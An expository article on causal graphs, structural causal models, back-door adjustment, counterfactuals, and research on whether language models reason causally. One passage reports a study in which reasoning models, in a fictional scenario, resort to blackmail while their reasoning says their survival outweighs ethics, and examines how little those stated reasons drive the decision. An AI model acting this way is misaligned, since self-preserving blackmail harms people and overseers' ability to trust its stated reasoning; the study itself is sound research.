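# Explicit causal structure in language-model systems: causal graphs and structural causal models

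## Causal graphs and structural causal models

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next, and it writes by picking one fragment after another. A causal graph is a diagram of what causes what, such as a disease causing symptoms or interest rates affecting spending. A structural causal model (SCM) adds the rules by which causes produce their effects, so one can compute what an action would do before taking it. Researchers now build systems that combine language models with causal models. Some include a causal graph in the language model's input. Others run the causal model as a separate program and use the language model to translate questions into its terms.

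Causal models are much older than language models. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces them to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in the 1920s wanted to express mathematically that diseases cause symptoms and not the reverse. Wright would write y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease, y the severity of the symptom and u everything else that affects the symptom. The equation can be solved for x as easily as for y, so Wright added a graph to show the direction of causation. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl combined such equations with graphical models from artificial intelligence and with potential outcomes, a notation from statistics in which Y(1) and Y(0) stand for the same person's outcomes with and without a treatment. Statisticians and economists still use all of these formalisms. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*,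 compare them and conclude that an argument in one can often be translated into another.

### Graphs and mechanisms

Suppose a hospital records whether each patient's illness is severe (Z), whether the patient takes a certain treatment (X), and whether the patient recovers (Y). Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Doctors prescribe the treatment more often to the severely ill, and both severity and treatment affect recovery. The causal graph therefore has three arrows: Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y.

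In general, a causal graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Its nodes are variables, its arrows run from direct causes to their effects, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. The direct causes of a variable are its parents, and all variables downstream of it are its descendants. Severity is a confounder, or common cause, of treatment and recovery. The encyclopedia entry *Causal Models* (2018) points out that whether a cause counts as direct depends on the choice of variables. If the hospital also recorded the concentration of the drug in the blood, a path through that concentration might replace the arrow from treatment to recovery. The concentration would then be a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect.

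Leaving an arrow out is also an assumption. The hospital's graph shows no hidden common cause of treatment and recovery, so anyone who uses it assumes that income, for example, does not influence both. A hidden common cause is usually drawn as a double-headed arrow between the two variables it affects.

For the SCM, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a definition with four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V that the model accounts for; a function for each variable in V, which computes it from its parents and from background variables; and a probability distribution over U. The function for a variable is its mechanism, and the background variables play the part of noise. Here is one possible SCM for the hospital, with three noise terms that take independent random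 values, uniform between 0 and 1:

- Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.5, and otherwise 0
- X = 1 if U_X < 0.2 + 0.6Z, and otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.8 + 0.1X − 0.4Z, and otherwise 0

Half of the patients are severely ill. Of these, 80% take the treatment, compared with 20% of the mild cases. Severely ill patients recover with probability 0.5 if they take the treatment and 0.4 if they do not. For mild cases, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. The noise term U_Y represents everything else that affects recovery, including age and luck. Given values for the three noise terms, the equations determine everything the hospital records about a patient. The graph shows only which variables enter which function.

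### Independence, colliders and equivalent graphs

A causal graph has consequences that can be tested in data. If the noise terms are independent, then each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. This property, called the Markov condition, lets us write the joint probability as a product with one factor per mechanism. In the hospital example, P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z).

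Researchers use a test called d-separation to find every independence that follows from a graph. It examines the paths between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows at first, and determines whether each path is open or blocked. Three arrangements of arrows help determine the result.

- In a chain, A → B → C, the outer variables are associated, and holding B fixed removes the association. If a treatment works only through the concentration of a drug in the blood, then among patients with the same concentration it makes no further difference who took how much.
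- In a fork, A ← B → C, the outer variables are again associated, and again holding B fixed removes the association. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use the standard case of hot weather, which raises both ice cream sales and violent crime.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, matters are the other way round. Two dice and their total form a collider. The dice are independent, but somebody who knows the total can work out one die from the other. Conditioning on a collider, or on a descendant of it, creates an association where there was none.

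A set of variables blocks a path if the set contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path contains a collider that is outside the set and has no descendants in it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set, whatever the model's functions are.

Inferring the graph from data requires a further assumption, called faithfulness, that every independence in the data is explained by missing arrows. This assumption would fail if, for example, a treatment helped through one route and harmed through another, and the two effects cancelled exactly. The treatment and the outcome would then be independent even though arrows connect them. *Causal Models* reports a proof that such exact cancellations have measure zero in linear models, meaning that a random choice of coefficients would almost surely avoid them. The entry still treats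 faithfulness as a methodological rule, because nothing in the nature of causation rules out an exact balance.

Even with perfect data and faithfulness, observations usually don't determine the graph. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all imply that A and C are associated but become independent given B, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them. The collider A → B ← C implies a pattern that no other DAG on three variables shares. Graphs that imply the same independencies form an equivalence class, usually summarized by a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG). As Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) explain in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, an edge in the CPDAG has a direction if every graph in the class orients it the same way, and has none if the class contains both orientations. The two chains and the fork share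 the CPDAG A — B — C, while the collider keeps both its arrows. A causal claim follows from the observations only if it is true in every graph in the class.

Causal discovery is the inference of a graph from data, experiments or background knowledge. The classical PC algorithm removes the edge between any two variables it finds independent, either outright or conditional on others, then orients the colliders, then orients any other edges whose direction follows. On the hospital's records, it would remove no edges and find no colliders, because all three variables are associated and conditioning on any one leaves the other two associated. Six graphs fit the records equally well, one for each ordering of the three variables, so the CPDAG is a triangle with no arrowheads. Ruling out any graph in which recovery causes severe illness requires background knowledge about hospitals.

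Other information can shrink the class. If later variables cannot cause earlier ones, and the analyst knows the order and has measured every common cause, perfect data determine the graph. Assumptions about the functions can also help. If the functions are linear and the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed, the analyst can infer the direction of an arrow between just two variables from their joint distribution. Experiments can also settle directions that observational data leave open.

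### Observing and intervening

Pearl arranged questions about causal systems as a ladder with three levels. Association questions concern what we can infer about one variable from another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Intervention questions concern the result of an action, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactual questions concern a particular past case, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Bareinboim and colleagues call these levels seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) matches the levels to machine learning. It places ordinary learning from recorded data at the association level and multi-armed bandits (programs that learn by trying options and recording the rewards) at the intervention level. It lists no standard method for counterfactuals.

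The notation do(X = x) marks an intervention, in which somebody sets X to x from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In an SCM, this replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism alone. In the graph, it deletes the arrows that point into X. Bareinboim and colleagues show how much observing a value can differ from setting it, using a game in which players learn only the sum and the difference of two dice. The difference is zero with probability 1/6. If a player observes a sum of 2, both dice show one, so the difference is certainly zero. But if someone intervenes by misreporting the sum as 2, the dice have not changed, and the probability stays at 1/6.

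The hospital's records contain the same trap. For 1,000 patients the probabilities above give these counts:

| Illness | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 290 | 500 | 360 |

Within each row, the recovery rate is ten percentage points higher for treated patients than for untreated patients. Overall, however, only 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were severely ill to begin with. Anyone who judged the treatment by the overall rates would wrongly withdraw it.

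Now suppose the hospital treats everybody. Then 250 of the 500 severe cases and 450 of the 500 mild cases recover, 700 in all. If it treats nobody, 200 severe cases and 400 mild cases recover, 600 in all. So P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.70 and P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.60. The average causal effect is +0.10, whereas the raw comparison gave −0.14.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive the general rule from what an intervention leaves alone. Write P′ for probabilities in the altered system, where nothing influences X. Handing out the treatment differently does not change how many patients are severely ill, so P′(Z=z) = P(Z=z). Nor does it change how a patient of given severity responds, so P′(Y=y | X=x, Z=z) = P(Y=y | X=x, Z=z). And since the arrow from Z to X has gone, severity and treatment are independent in the altered system. Averaging over severity then gives the back-door formula, also known as the adjustment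 formula:

P(Y=y | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=y | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z)

For the treated this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70, and for the untreated 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y=y | X=x) is the same sum weighted by P(Z=z | X=x). For treated patients those weights are 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones, which gives 0.58. In this example, seeing and doing differ only in the weights. A randomised trial makes the two sets of weights equal because a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so severity no longer affects who is treated.

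Everything on the right-hand side of the formula comes from records, without an experiment. Identification means showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available data under the assumed graph. For this formula, the test is the back-door criterion, which requires a set of variables that contains no descendant of X and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. Severity qualifies because it blocks the only such path, X ← Z → Y. If the arrow between X and Z ran the other way, the raw 0.58 and 0.72 would be the right answer. When the confounder hasn't been measured, other formulas sometimes work, such as the front-door formula, which uses a mediator.

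Published examples show that confounding can make a treatment look either worse or better than it is. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell adjust data on 700 patients for sex and find that 83% would recover if everyone took the drug and 78% if no one did, although the combined figures favour not taking it. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which the raw survival rates are 74% with the drug and 32% without it, but 25% would survive if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did. Analysts therefore have no safe rule of thumb for discounting a correlation for confounding. The correction depends on the causal graph, which the data did not supply. Pearl's 2009 survey states the general principle that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test.

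### Counterfactuals and the need for functions

The effect of an intervention describes what happens in general, or in the next case. A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one observed case if one thing had been different and the noise had stayed the same. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet. A player is offered $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, calls heads and loses. On average, calling heads wins as much as calling tails, so the effect of intervening on the call is zero. But because this flip came up tails, the player would have won $10,000 by calling tails.

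Computing a counterfactual takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Take the SCM Y = 2X + U, where U is noise, and suppose that in one case X was 1 and Y was 5. The counterfactual to compute is the value Y would have had if X had been 0.

1. Abduction: use the observation to infer the noise. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, the noise was 3.
2. Action: replace the mechanism for X with X = 0.
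3. Prediction: compute Y with the inferred noise. Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

An intervention on a new case would skip the first step, abduction. Because U is unknown, do(X = 0) gives Y = U, which is a probability distribution over values. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) distinguishes the three kinds of question in the same way. The procedure answers a question about an intervention if abduction is left out, and one about association if the action is left out. In lecture slides, Pearl (2014) applies all three steps to a student named Joe, who scored 1.9 on a test after one unit of study. In the model, Joe's score rises by 0.4 for each unit of study and by 0.7 for each unit of a tutoring-like treatment, of which he had 0.5. These account for 0.75 of his score, so his noise term is 1.15, and with twice the study he would have scored 2.30.

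The observation often narrows the range of possible noise values without determining the exact value. Suppose that a severely ill patient took the treatment and recovered. The third equation of the hospital's SCM implies that U_Y was below 0.5. Without treatment, the patient would have recovered only if U_Y was below 0.4. So there is a 0.8 probability that the patient would have recovered anyway, and a 0.2 probability that the treatment made the difference.

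None of this is possible with the graph alone. The model Y = 2X + U has the graph X → Y, and so does a different SCM in which Y = 2 + U when X is 1 and Y = −U when X is 0. If the noise is distributed symmetrically around zero, U and −U have the same distribution, so the two models agree on the distribution of every observation and experimental result. In the second model, abduction still gives U = 3, but prediction gives Y = −3 instead of 3. The hospital's model can be changed in the same way. If severely ill, untreated patients recover when U_Y is above 0.6 instead of below 0.4, forty per cent of them still recover, so all the recovery rates stay the same. But the probability that the treatment made the difference for the patient above rises from 0.2 to 1.

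Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are the norm. For almost every SCM, there is another that matches it on all interventions but differs on some counterfactual, and another that matches it on all observations but differs on some intervention. Here "almost every" means that an SCM picked at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. Inferring the effects of interventions from observations, or counterfactuals from interventions, therefore requires extra knowledge. A graph can provide some of it, and together with observations can identify the effect of an intervention, as with severity and treatment.

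A graph and probabilities can put limits on the probability of a counterfactual, even without the functions. *Causal Models* gives the example of a lawsuit over whether Ted, who worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer, would have escaped the disease without the exposure. Among people like him, 11% of those exposed develop lung cancer, compared with 6% of those not exposed. At one extreme, exposure never protects anyone, so the 6% would fall ill in any case and 5 in every 11 exposed patients owe their illness to asbestos. At the other extreme, the people who would fall ill if exposed are entirely different from those who would fall ill if not exposed, so every exposed patient owes their illness to asbestos. The probability that Ted would have escaped the disease is therefore between 0.45 and 1. American civil courts require a claim to be more probable than not, and these figures don't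 settle whether Ted's is, because the range extends below 0.5.

Counterfactuals can also change one's opinion of a policy. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example, giving the drug to everyone lowers survival from 40% to 25%. The full SCM shows that only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. The doctors had been choosing well, which the drug's average effect does not show.

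### What a language model computes, and where causal structure can join it

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model generates text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, from which it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampler draws a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the sampler draws an end marker. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

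The output is thus P(next token | text so far), a conditional probability with no do-operator. Its variables are tokens, so illness, treatment and recovery appear only as words. The calculation has no separate part where one could look up or delete a causal arrow between them. Researchers who want such a part have to add it, and they have found six places to do so.

- The prompt, which is the text that the model reads before it answers. A person can write the graph there, or the model can write it first and then consult it. Sun and colleagues have a model record a CPDAG in a fixed format, with separate fields for colliders and for edges with and without a direction, and then check a claim against that record. An ordinary chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, has no fixed place for these facts. The format ensures only that the fields are readable; whether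 the graph is a valid one still depends on the model.
- The index for retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents relevant to a question and places them in the prompt. If its index links events by cause and effect, the search can follow arrows from an event to its causes, including causes that share no wording with the question.
- An external program. The language model translates a question from English into variables and a query such as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), and a conventional program that contains the graph or the SCM does the arithmetic.
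- The sampler. One way to draw a token is to add random noise to every score and take the highest total. Ravfogel and colleagues treat that noise as the U of an SCM. Abduction then infers the noise behind an existing sentence, and prediction gives the sentence that an altered model would have written with the same noise. The choice of sampler matters here for the reason that functions mattered above: two samplers can have identical probabilities and yield different counterfactuals.
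- The training data. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, generate random graphs of ten variables, give every variable a function with random coefficients, and sample from the resulting SCMs to make questions with known answers. The solution to each question finds a set of variables that meets the back-door criterion and then does the calculation. Training on such material alters the language model itself, and no causal program has to run when somebody later asks it something.
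- An agent's choice of action. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings over many steps. Some agents have a world model, a component that predicts how the environment will change after an action. If that component is a causal model, the agent can compare its options by what each would bring about.

An agent that mistakes an association for an effect can choose the wrong action. In an example from *Causal Models*, Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot notice and that makes her likely both to eat bananas and to have a migraine. Bananas don't cause migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on days when she does not. She values a banana at one unit and a migraine at minus twenty. If she plans by those observed probabilities, eating a banana has an expected value of about −12 and abstaining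 has one of −2.4, so she abstains. But her choice is an intervention. The probability of a migraine is 0.26 under both do(eat) and do(abstain), so the expected values are −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, and she should eat the banana. Some philosophers reply that a person who knows she is choosing freely would no longer believe that the deficiency governs her choice, and would reach the same decision from ordinary conditional probabilities. This reply also amounts to deleting the arrow from the deficiency to eating the banana.

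## Does a model trained on text need an explicit causal model?

Drawing a causal graph takes expert time, and a good enough language model might make this work unnecessary. The argument for drawing one anyway has three premises: observations alone do not determine what an intervention would do; language models, which learn by observing text, repeat causal statements without using a causal model; and a causal model must be explicit to be useful. There is a serious objection to each premise.

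### Text contains the results of experiments

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that observations almost never determine all the effects of interventions. On its face, the theorem rules out causal knowledge in any system that learns only from observations, as a language model does when it trains on text. More text would not help, since a larger sample of observations still contains no interventions.

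But text differs from a hospital's records, because people write down what they have learned from experiments. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "loop hole" in the theorem. Its example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, for which national wealth is a plausible common cause. In a simplified version, three coin flips decide whether a country is rich, whether it likes chocolate and whether it is good at science. Rich countries that like chocolate eat a lot of it, and rich countries that are good at science win many prizes. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, but half of the heavy chocolate eaters do, because all of them are rich. If somebody made every country eat a lot of chocolate, a quarter of countries would still win many prizes.

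Statistics on chocolate and prizes alone cannot show whether to expect a quarter or a half. Suppose a second system has one variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of the first. Anyone who observes W learns that no arrow runs from chocolate to prizes, so the answer is a quarter. Zečević and colleagues call the second system a meta SCM, meaning one whose observations answer questions about interventions in another system. An encyclopedia article that explains what causes what gives its reader the same kind of information as W.

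Pearl accepted this point in a 2023 interview with Amstat News, saying that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, Wu and Yu go further and argue that models such as GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's earlier critique of artificial intelligence, though they still think it worthwhile to give agents a causal inference engine. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that systems trained only on recorded data can learn strategies for finding causes by experiment and use them once they are able to act, particularly if the data include explanations. Confounding remains a problem for these systems, and the paper predicts that practice at acting would generally make their strategies more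 robust.

The theorem still applies wherever the text omits or misstates causal facts. A model may learn a true statement about altitude and temperature from an encyclopedia, but it also learns from texts that make false causal claims. Nobody has published an account of why the doctors in one particular hospital prescribed a treatment last year. Like any other analyst, a language model that receives the hospital's recovery rates of 58% and 72% needs causal assumptions from another source. It may guess from general knowledge that doctors treated the sickest patients first, but the rates do not supply that assumption.

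### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues also use the loophole to explain why language models sometimes get causal questions right. They conjecture that a model answers correctly only when the causal fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. In that case the model is a "causal parrot", and its correct answers about familiar systems would not be evidence that it could work out an unfamiliar one. Further training, or fine-tuning on a special subject, would give the model more facts to repeat but would not turn it into a causal model.

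Proving this would require finding the meta SCM behind the training data and showing that the causal facts were the best answers under the training objective. Zečević and colleagues call both steps arguably infeasible, so they tested only whether models give the right answers. In one set of questions, models had to say whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 got 45% right, while always answering yes would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got everything right, but an earlier version of the questions had been online before its training, so it may have memorised them.

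The results of a smaller test are harder to explain by memory because its questions used the invented words Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly without any worked examples. One could reply that texts state the rule for joining two causal steps and that GPT-4 repeated it. But this reply weakens the conjecture considerably, because a system that applies a general rule to new names is doing some causal inference, wherever it got the rule.

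The best-known results on the other side come from *Causal reasoning and large language models* (2023), in which Kıcıman and colleagues found that language models were highly accurate on the Tübingen pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of variables. The task is to decide which variable in each pair causes the other. Zečević and colleagues object that the models received only the names of the variables, such as altitude and temperature, and none of the measurements. They add that the compilers of the collection do not guarantee that all its answers are correct. One odd pair is the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk.

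Kıcıman and colleagues themselves found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised all or much of the collection. The two camps therefore disagree more about what to call the models' performance than about what the models did. Recalling the direction of a known cause can be very useful. For example, a model trained on text about hospitals can rule out a graph in which recovery causes severe illness, which the hospital's data could not do. But a high score on well-known pairs does not show that a model can infer anything about a system nobody has described.

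### Tests that recall cannot pass

*A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) surveys 39 datasets and tasks and concludes that models could probably solve many of them by retrieving knowledge. One item quotes a news report about a woman who was suspended from her job and came back with a gun, and asks whether "suspended" and "injuring" are causally related, which the wording alone suggests. In longer stories, causes usually come before their effects, so a model can do well by assuming that the earlier event is the cause. Yang and colleagues considered CLadder, which puts formal causal questions into short stories, perhaps the most advanced benchmark of the time, but thought that even there prior knowledge could reveal the direction of a causal arrow. They recommend questions about interventions and counterfactuals,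 and data that cannot have been in a model's training set.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, put some of this into practice. They took pairs of events from annotated passages and asked three advanced models, without showing them the passage, whether one event caused the other. They kept a pair only if all three models saw no inherent causal link. For each of 4,145 passages, they then wrote three multiple-choice questions with five options each: one about a cause given in the passage, one about the result of a new action, and one about what would have happened if a past event had been different. These are the percentages of correct answers for two models that received no worked examples:

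| | Cause in the passage | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |

Guessing would score 20%, and the models did not know these causal links beforehand, so the results are evidence against the strict form of the parrot conjecture. But the models' accuracy falls as the questions move up the ladder. Li and colleagues found that on questions about causes the models tended to choose true but irrelevant facts, while on the other two kinds they more often departed from the passage. The questions test whether a model can follow a causal story. They involve no probabilities or confounders to adjust for, so the results are little evidence of whether GPT-5 could find the effect of the hospital's treatment.

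Open-ended questions leave more room for error. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.4 turned each answer into a graph of causal claims and checked whether the answer's text supported each arrow. It also marked the answer against a list of requirements, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. These scores are hard to interpret as error rates. GPT-5.4 both drew and judged the graphs, so an arrow it extracted by mistake would count against the model that wrote the answer. A supported arrow also means only that the answer expressed the claim clearly, and the claim may still be false.

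In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to measure causal reasoning separately from knowledge. A model answers a question, answers it again after the premises are changed, and answers a third time after a second change undoes the first. The first and third answers should agree, even if both are wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, most of the small open models tested were right more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. On a test about short Python programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. A model can score well on this measure by copying its first answer, since all three answers are part of the same text. Even so, discarding inconsistent attempts and trying again raised accuracy on altered problems without requiring a causal graph.

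### Causal models inside capable agents

If language models can do some causal inference without help, they may have learned a causal model that nobody wrote down. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model if it copes with enough changes to its environment.

Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a patient's record will say "recovered". The hospital announces that it will record a random fraction q of patients as not recovered, regardless of what happens to them, and treat everyone else. The probability of recovery under do(X=1) is 0.70, so the probability of a recorded recovery is (1 − q) × 0.70. The best guess is "recovered" until this probability falls to one half, at q = 2/7, or about 0.29. If the hospital withholds treatment from everyone else instead, the probability of recovery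 under do(X=0) is 0.60, and the best guess changes at q = 1/6, or about 0.17. Someone who knows only the values of q at which the agent changes its guess can calculate both recovery probabilities from them. An agent that used the raw recovery rates would change its guess at about 0.14 and 0.31, and would lose points whenever q fell between its own threshold and the correct one.

Richens and Everitt extend this to whole graphs. In the tasks they consider, an agent makes a decision and receives a utility, or score, that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment can change through local interventions or random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable independently of the other variables, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. For almost all such tasks, the agent's optimal decisions under all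 these changes determine the causal graph and joint probabilities of the variables that influence the utility. If the agent's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the optimum, is at most a small δ, its decisions determine an approximate model, in which errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ and weak arrows may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions for all the changes.

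The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must do well under changes to every variable in the environment, including variables it never observes. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment, but must assess the patients' risks without trial and error. The agent's decision must also have no influence on the parts of the environment that affect its score, so the theorem covers predicting a patient's risk but not prescribing a treatment. Richens and Everitt expected the proof to extend to decisions like prescribing, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

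Two other successors deal with agents that act over many steps. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can reach goals made up of n successive subgoals, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. If an action leads to some next state with probability p, one can estimate p from the agent's choices to within √(2p(1−p)/((n−1)(1−δ))). For p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.07. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible subgoals, and its choice is used to infer which one is more likely to succeed. The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, because even their optimal choices give no information about these probabilities.

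*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) obtains a similar result for agents that do well only on average and sometimes choose at random. If an agent's actions count as interventions, its choices approximately determine the probabilities of the next state under do(action). These choices do not generally determine how variables within a single state affect each other. They also do not determine counterfactuals, which would require an SCM that specifies the noise, so an agent that acts well may still be unable to say what would have happened to a particular patient.

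None of these theorems shows that today's language models have the required competence. Richens and Everitt point out that training on many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but the agent still cannot learn one that its training data do not identify. The missing assumption about why doctors prescribed a treatment is therefore as much a problem for an implicit causal model as for an explicit one.

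The theorems also leave open whether people could inspect or correct such a model in practice. Richens and Everitt are hopeful, and they recovered causal graphs from the decisions of simulated agents in environments with two hidden variables. But their method requires observing the agent's decisions under many different changes to the environment, and its accuracy depends on the agent's regret. Measuring regret requires knowing what the best decisions would have been, which requires experiments or a causal model from elsewhere. If the recovered graph contained a false arrow, the theorems don't show which of the network's weights to change, whereas a false arrow in a written graph could be deleted directly.

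The hospital would therefore have reasons to write down a causal graph even if it had an excellent language model. Nobody can estimate the treatment's effect from the hospital's records without stating how the doctors chose which patients to treat. The language model's correct answers about well-known drugs are weak evidence that it will be right about a new one, because it could have reproduced those answers from its training text. Even if the model reasons correctly, its answer may not show which arrows it relied on, whereas a doctor can object to a specific arrow in a written graph.

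## What a causal graph assumes and what a wrong graph does

In a system that includes a language model, an arrow in a written graph, such as "treatment → recovery", can describe the hospital, a document about the hospital, or how the model arrives at its answer. Evidence about one of these may not bear on the other two, so a doctor who objects to the arrow must first know which one it describes.

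### The world, the document and the model

- If the arrow describes the hospital, it means that changing who takes the treatment would change who recovers. A randomised trial could refute it.
- If it describes a document, such as a leaflet, it means that the text presents the treatment as a cause of recovery. Anyone can check this by reading the leaflet, and the arrow is correct even if the drug is useless. Graphs that a program extracts from documents for retrieval are of this kind.
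- If it describes the language model, it means that changing the words about treatment in the prompt would change the model's answer about recovery. The test is to edit the prompt and run the model again.

Graphs of the third kind usually have few variables. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) uses the instruction, the chain of thought and the answer, and compares four ways of connecting them. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the chain of thought. In a common-cause graph, the instruction affects both the chain of thought and the answer, but no arrow joins the chain of thought to the answer, so editing the chain of thought would not change the answer. In full connection, the instruction affects the chain of thought, and both affect the answer. In isolation, neither affects the answer. Full connection is the usual case for a model that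 writes from left to right, because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds a fourth variable for the long exploratory thinking that newer models do before they write a chain of thought for the user.

It is easy to confuse the causal graph of a problem with the causal graph of a model's reasoning about it. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) assumes that the causal relations between a model's reasoning steps reflect the real causal graph of the problem. But under the common-cause graph, a model could write a perfect account of the hospital without using that account to produce its answer.

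In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a gap between models' stated reasons and their behaviour. They studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the models resort to blackmail. The chains of thought included sentences saying, in effect, that the model's survival mattered more than ethics, so a causal graph drawn from the text would have an arrow from self-preservation to blackmail. They regenerated the reasoning from each sentence onwards, 100 times per sentence, and compared the outcomes. When no self-preservation sentence remained anywhere in the text, the models' decisions hardly changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence.

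A developer can sometimes make a language model fit a causal graph by changing the model, whereas a medical researcher cannot remove the direct effect of severe illness on recovery. *CASE* (2026), for example, blocks the direct connections from the instruction to the answer's tokens, so the instruction can influence the answer only through the chain of thought.

### The assumptions behind the arrows

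*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) lists four standard assumptions: the Markov condition, faithfulness, acyclicity and the absence of hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, many algorithms can recover the CPDAG from unlimited data. An analyst who already has the graph can estimate an effect without assuming faithfulness, but needs well-defined variables, data on every option and mechanisms that remain stable under intervention.

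A variable is well defined if every way of setting it to a given value has the same result. This is hard to achieve in a prompt, because changing a patient's gender also means changing words. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 14.9%. Without the paraphrases, the gender result would have looked like evidence for an arrow from gender to diagnosis. Yang and colleagues also repeated an earlier analysis of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after the comparison with paraphrases. However, the comparison confirmed a gender bias in how models guess people's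 occupations from their biographies.

The correct arrows also depend on the choice of variables, as in the example of the drug's concentration in the blood. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) scores language models against published graphs, and it therefore acknowledges that some arrows it counts as errors may be valid.

Acyclicity means that no variable is its own cause, even indirectly. A language model that answers questions about one pair of variables at a time can easily violate it, because it doesn't check each answer against the others. In *Causal Order*, Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) questioned GPT-4 this way about a medical graph with 20 variables, and the combined answers contained more than 10,000 cycles. Volunteers without training in causality made the same mistake, producing an average of three cycles on a graph with seven variables.

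Some cycles reflect real feedback. For example, a chatbot's reply influences the user's next message, which influences the next reply. A DAG can represent this conversation if each message has its own node, but if all the replies share one node and all the user's messages share another, the graph has a cycle. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that an SCM with cycles can have no solution or several, and that a model with a unique solution can lose it after an intervention. Suppose pain (P) and sleeplessness (S) worsen each other, with P = cS + 1 and S = P. If c is 0.5, both equal 2. If an intervention sets c to 1, the equations together give P = P + 1, which has no solution.

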